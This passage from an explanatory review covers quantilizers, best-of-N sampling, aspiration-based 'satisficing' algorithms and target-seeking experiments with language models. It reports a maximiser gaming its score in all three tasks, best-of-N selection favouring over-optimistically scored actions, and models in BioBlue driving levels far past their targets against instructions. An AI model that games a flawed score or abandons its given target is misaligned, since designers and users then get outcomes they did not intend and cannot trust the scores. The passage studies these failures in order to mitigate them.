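The maximiser gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain the weaker results. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations, but only about four of the 380 pinball games.

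### Choosing the best of several answers

A contributor to a discussion at Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-N sampling, a common technique with language models, comes close without any special training. The model produces N answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is among the N, so its chance of being kept is at most N times its chance in a single draw. Best-of-N therefore satisfies the quantilizer's limit, with N in place of 1/q.

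The limit weakens as N grows. If a planner drew each plan as often as the caretakers choose it, the chance that it would draw and select the freezer plan is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 10% for N = 10 and 53% for N = 75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that control robots from camera images and verbal instructions. As N rose, the selected actions were increasingly those with over-optimistic scores.

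*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection becomes stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper calls the turning point in the second case the hacking threshold. In the freezer example, the threshold is at q = 0.5, where the expected true value is highest. A designer who could see only the scores could not locate it, because the expected score keeps rising to 100.

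A planner can hedge by spreading its choice over several high-scoring answers, so that no single overrated answer decides the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes instead to keep maximising but lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, so, like a quantilizer, it relies on typical behaviour being acceptable.

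### Keeping a total within a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, drop the idea that a higher score is better. The user names one or more measurable quantities and a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration. One task might be to buy ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. *The SatisfIA project*, a page by PIK, the Potsdam institute that hosts this research, gives the example of a machine that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

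With a single quantity, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could reach from each state and after each action.
2. Pick any action. Move the target range up or down just far enough to fit within the totals that this action allows, and narrow it if necessary.
3. If the range had to move, pick another action that moves it in the opposite direction. Set the odds between the two so that their ranges average out to lie within the original one.
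4. Choose between the two actions at random with those odds.
5. Observe the result, fit the range to the new state in a similar way, and repeat until the task ends.

Suppose the target is an expected total of 48 to 52. One action allows totals from 0 to 44, so the target moves down to 40–44. Another allows totals from 72 to 100, so the target moves up to 72–76. If the agent takes the first action with 75% probability and the second with 25% probability, the bottom of the averaged target is (0.75 × 40) + (0.25 × 72) = 48, and the top is (0.75 × 44) + (0.25 × 76) = 52.

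The agent meets its target on average, even though it now expects each available action to lead to a total outside the target. Meeting a target only on average is a serious weakness in some tasks. An even chance of no warming or four degrees of warming averages two degrees, which would satisfy the climate target. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the range close to the original, so that results vary less. The user can also set a target for the probability of an event, such as at most a 1% chance of exceeding two degrees.

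If there are several quantities, the range becomes a region. The algorithm approximates the attainable totals by a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three, and so on. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy. Dima and colleagues prove that if this shape overlaps the target, the agent's expected totals will fall within the target. The proof assumes a correct model of a finite world in which no state recurs. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which can be enormous, as in the planning tasks of Lindner and colleagues.

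When there is only one quantity, the agent works out the policy that maximises it along with other policies, so Pettit's complaint about wasted effort partly applies here too. But when the score may be wrong, the agent's designers want to give up what maximising would achieve.

A target range still doesn't determine which actions the agent should take. If the energy planner had to save between 50 and 60 units on average, it could switch off the freezers half the time and close the blinds the other half, for an average of 55. Dima and colleagues therefore propose further criteria for choosing among adequate actions, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which the agent could cause great disorder. The agent's safety depends largely on these criteria, which the proof about the target does not cover.

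The published tests are also limited. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many candidate policies the algorithm must try before it finds suitable corners, so they ran 1,000 simulations of ten-step tasks for each number of quantities from one to eight. With d quantities, the algorithm needed fewer than 2d + 1 tries on average, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities. They also show a single run on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent finished within its target. Neither test compares the agent's safety or performance with a maximiser's.

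Jobst Heitzig, who leads the project, has since returned to a form of maximising. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that a machine should increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. The machine maximises softly, so it chooses better actions more often but not always. All the values in their model are negative, and the probability of an action with value V is proportional to (−V)^−β. Between actions with values of −1 and −2, the machine chooses the better one twice as often when β is 1, and 1,024 times as often when β is 10. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they prove that certain desirable properties require particular formulas for measuring and combining people's power. Unlike an aspiration, this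 objective sets no level above which more is too much, so it depends more heavily on the measure of power being right.

### Experiments with target-seeking agents

In reinforcement learning, researchers have studied satisficing mainly as a way to learn quickly. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The agent always plays the machine with the highest value of

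share of past plays × (average payout − target level)

Suppose the agent has played machine 1 80 times, for an average payout of 0.7, and machine 2 20 times, for an average of 0.8. If the target is 0.6, their values are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agent stays with machine 1 even though machine 2 looks better. If the target is 0.9, the values are −0.16 and −0.02, so it tries machine 2.

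If no machine can reach the target, the agent never settles on one. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced the expected payout the agent lost by not always playing the best machine. If the target lies between the payouts of the best and second-best machines, only the best machine meets it, so satisficing becomes optimising. These results concern an agent that does not yet know its options. They assume the payouts measure what the designer wants, so they provide no evidence about what happens when the score is faulty.

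In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to a target when the rewards clearly favour doing so. They tested two small, now outdated models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps on each task. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating level close to a target. It received one point for each unit it consumed, but lost ten points for each unit of deviation whenever the level was more than ten units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

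When the models had two independent levels to maintain, both often began well and then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption by five units at a time until, at step 99, it consumed 325 units and the level was 10,984 above the target. It gained 325 points for the consumption and lost 109,840 for the deviation. In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. From step 11 of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal, which reached a total of 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

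The runaway behaviour scored very badly and went against both the instructions and the rewards, so it was not reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying patterns in their own earlier actions, or falling back on maximising a single quantity, but their experiments do not show which. They also picked out the failures by hand and did not report how often they occurred. Still, the runs show that a language model given a target may not keep to it, unlike an agent whose algorithm guarantees that it will.
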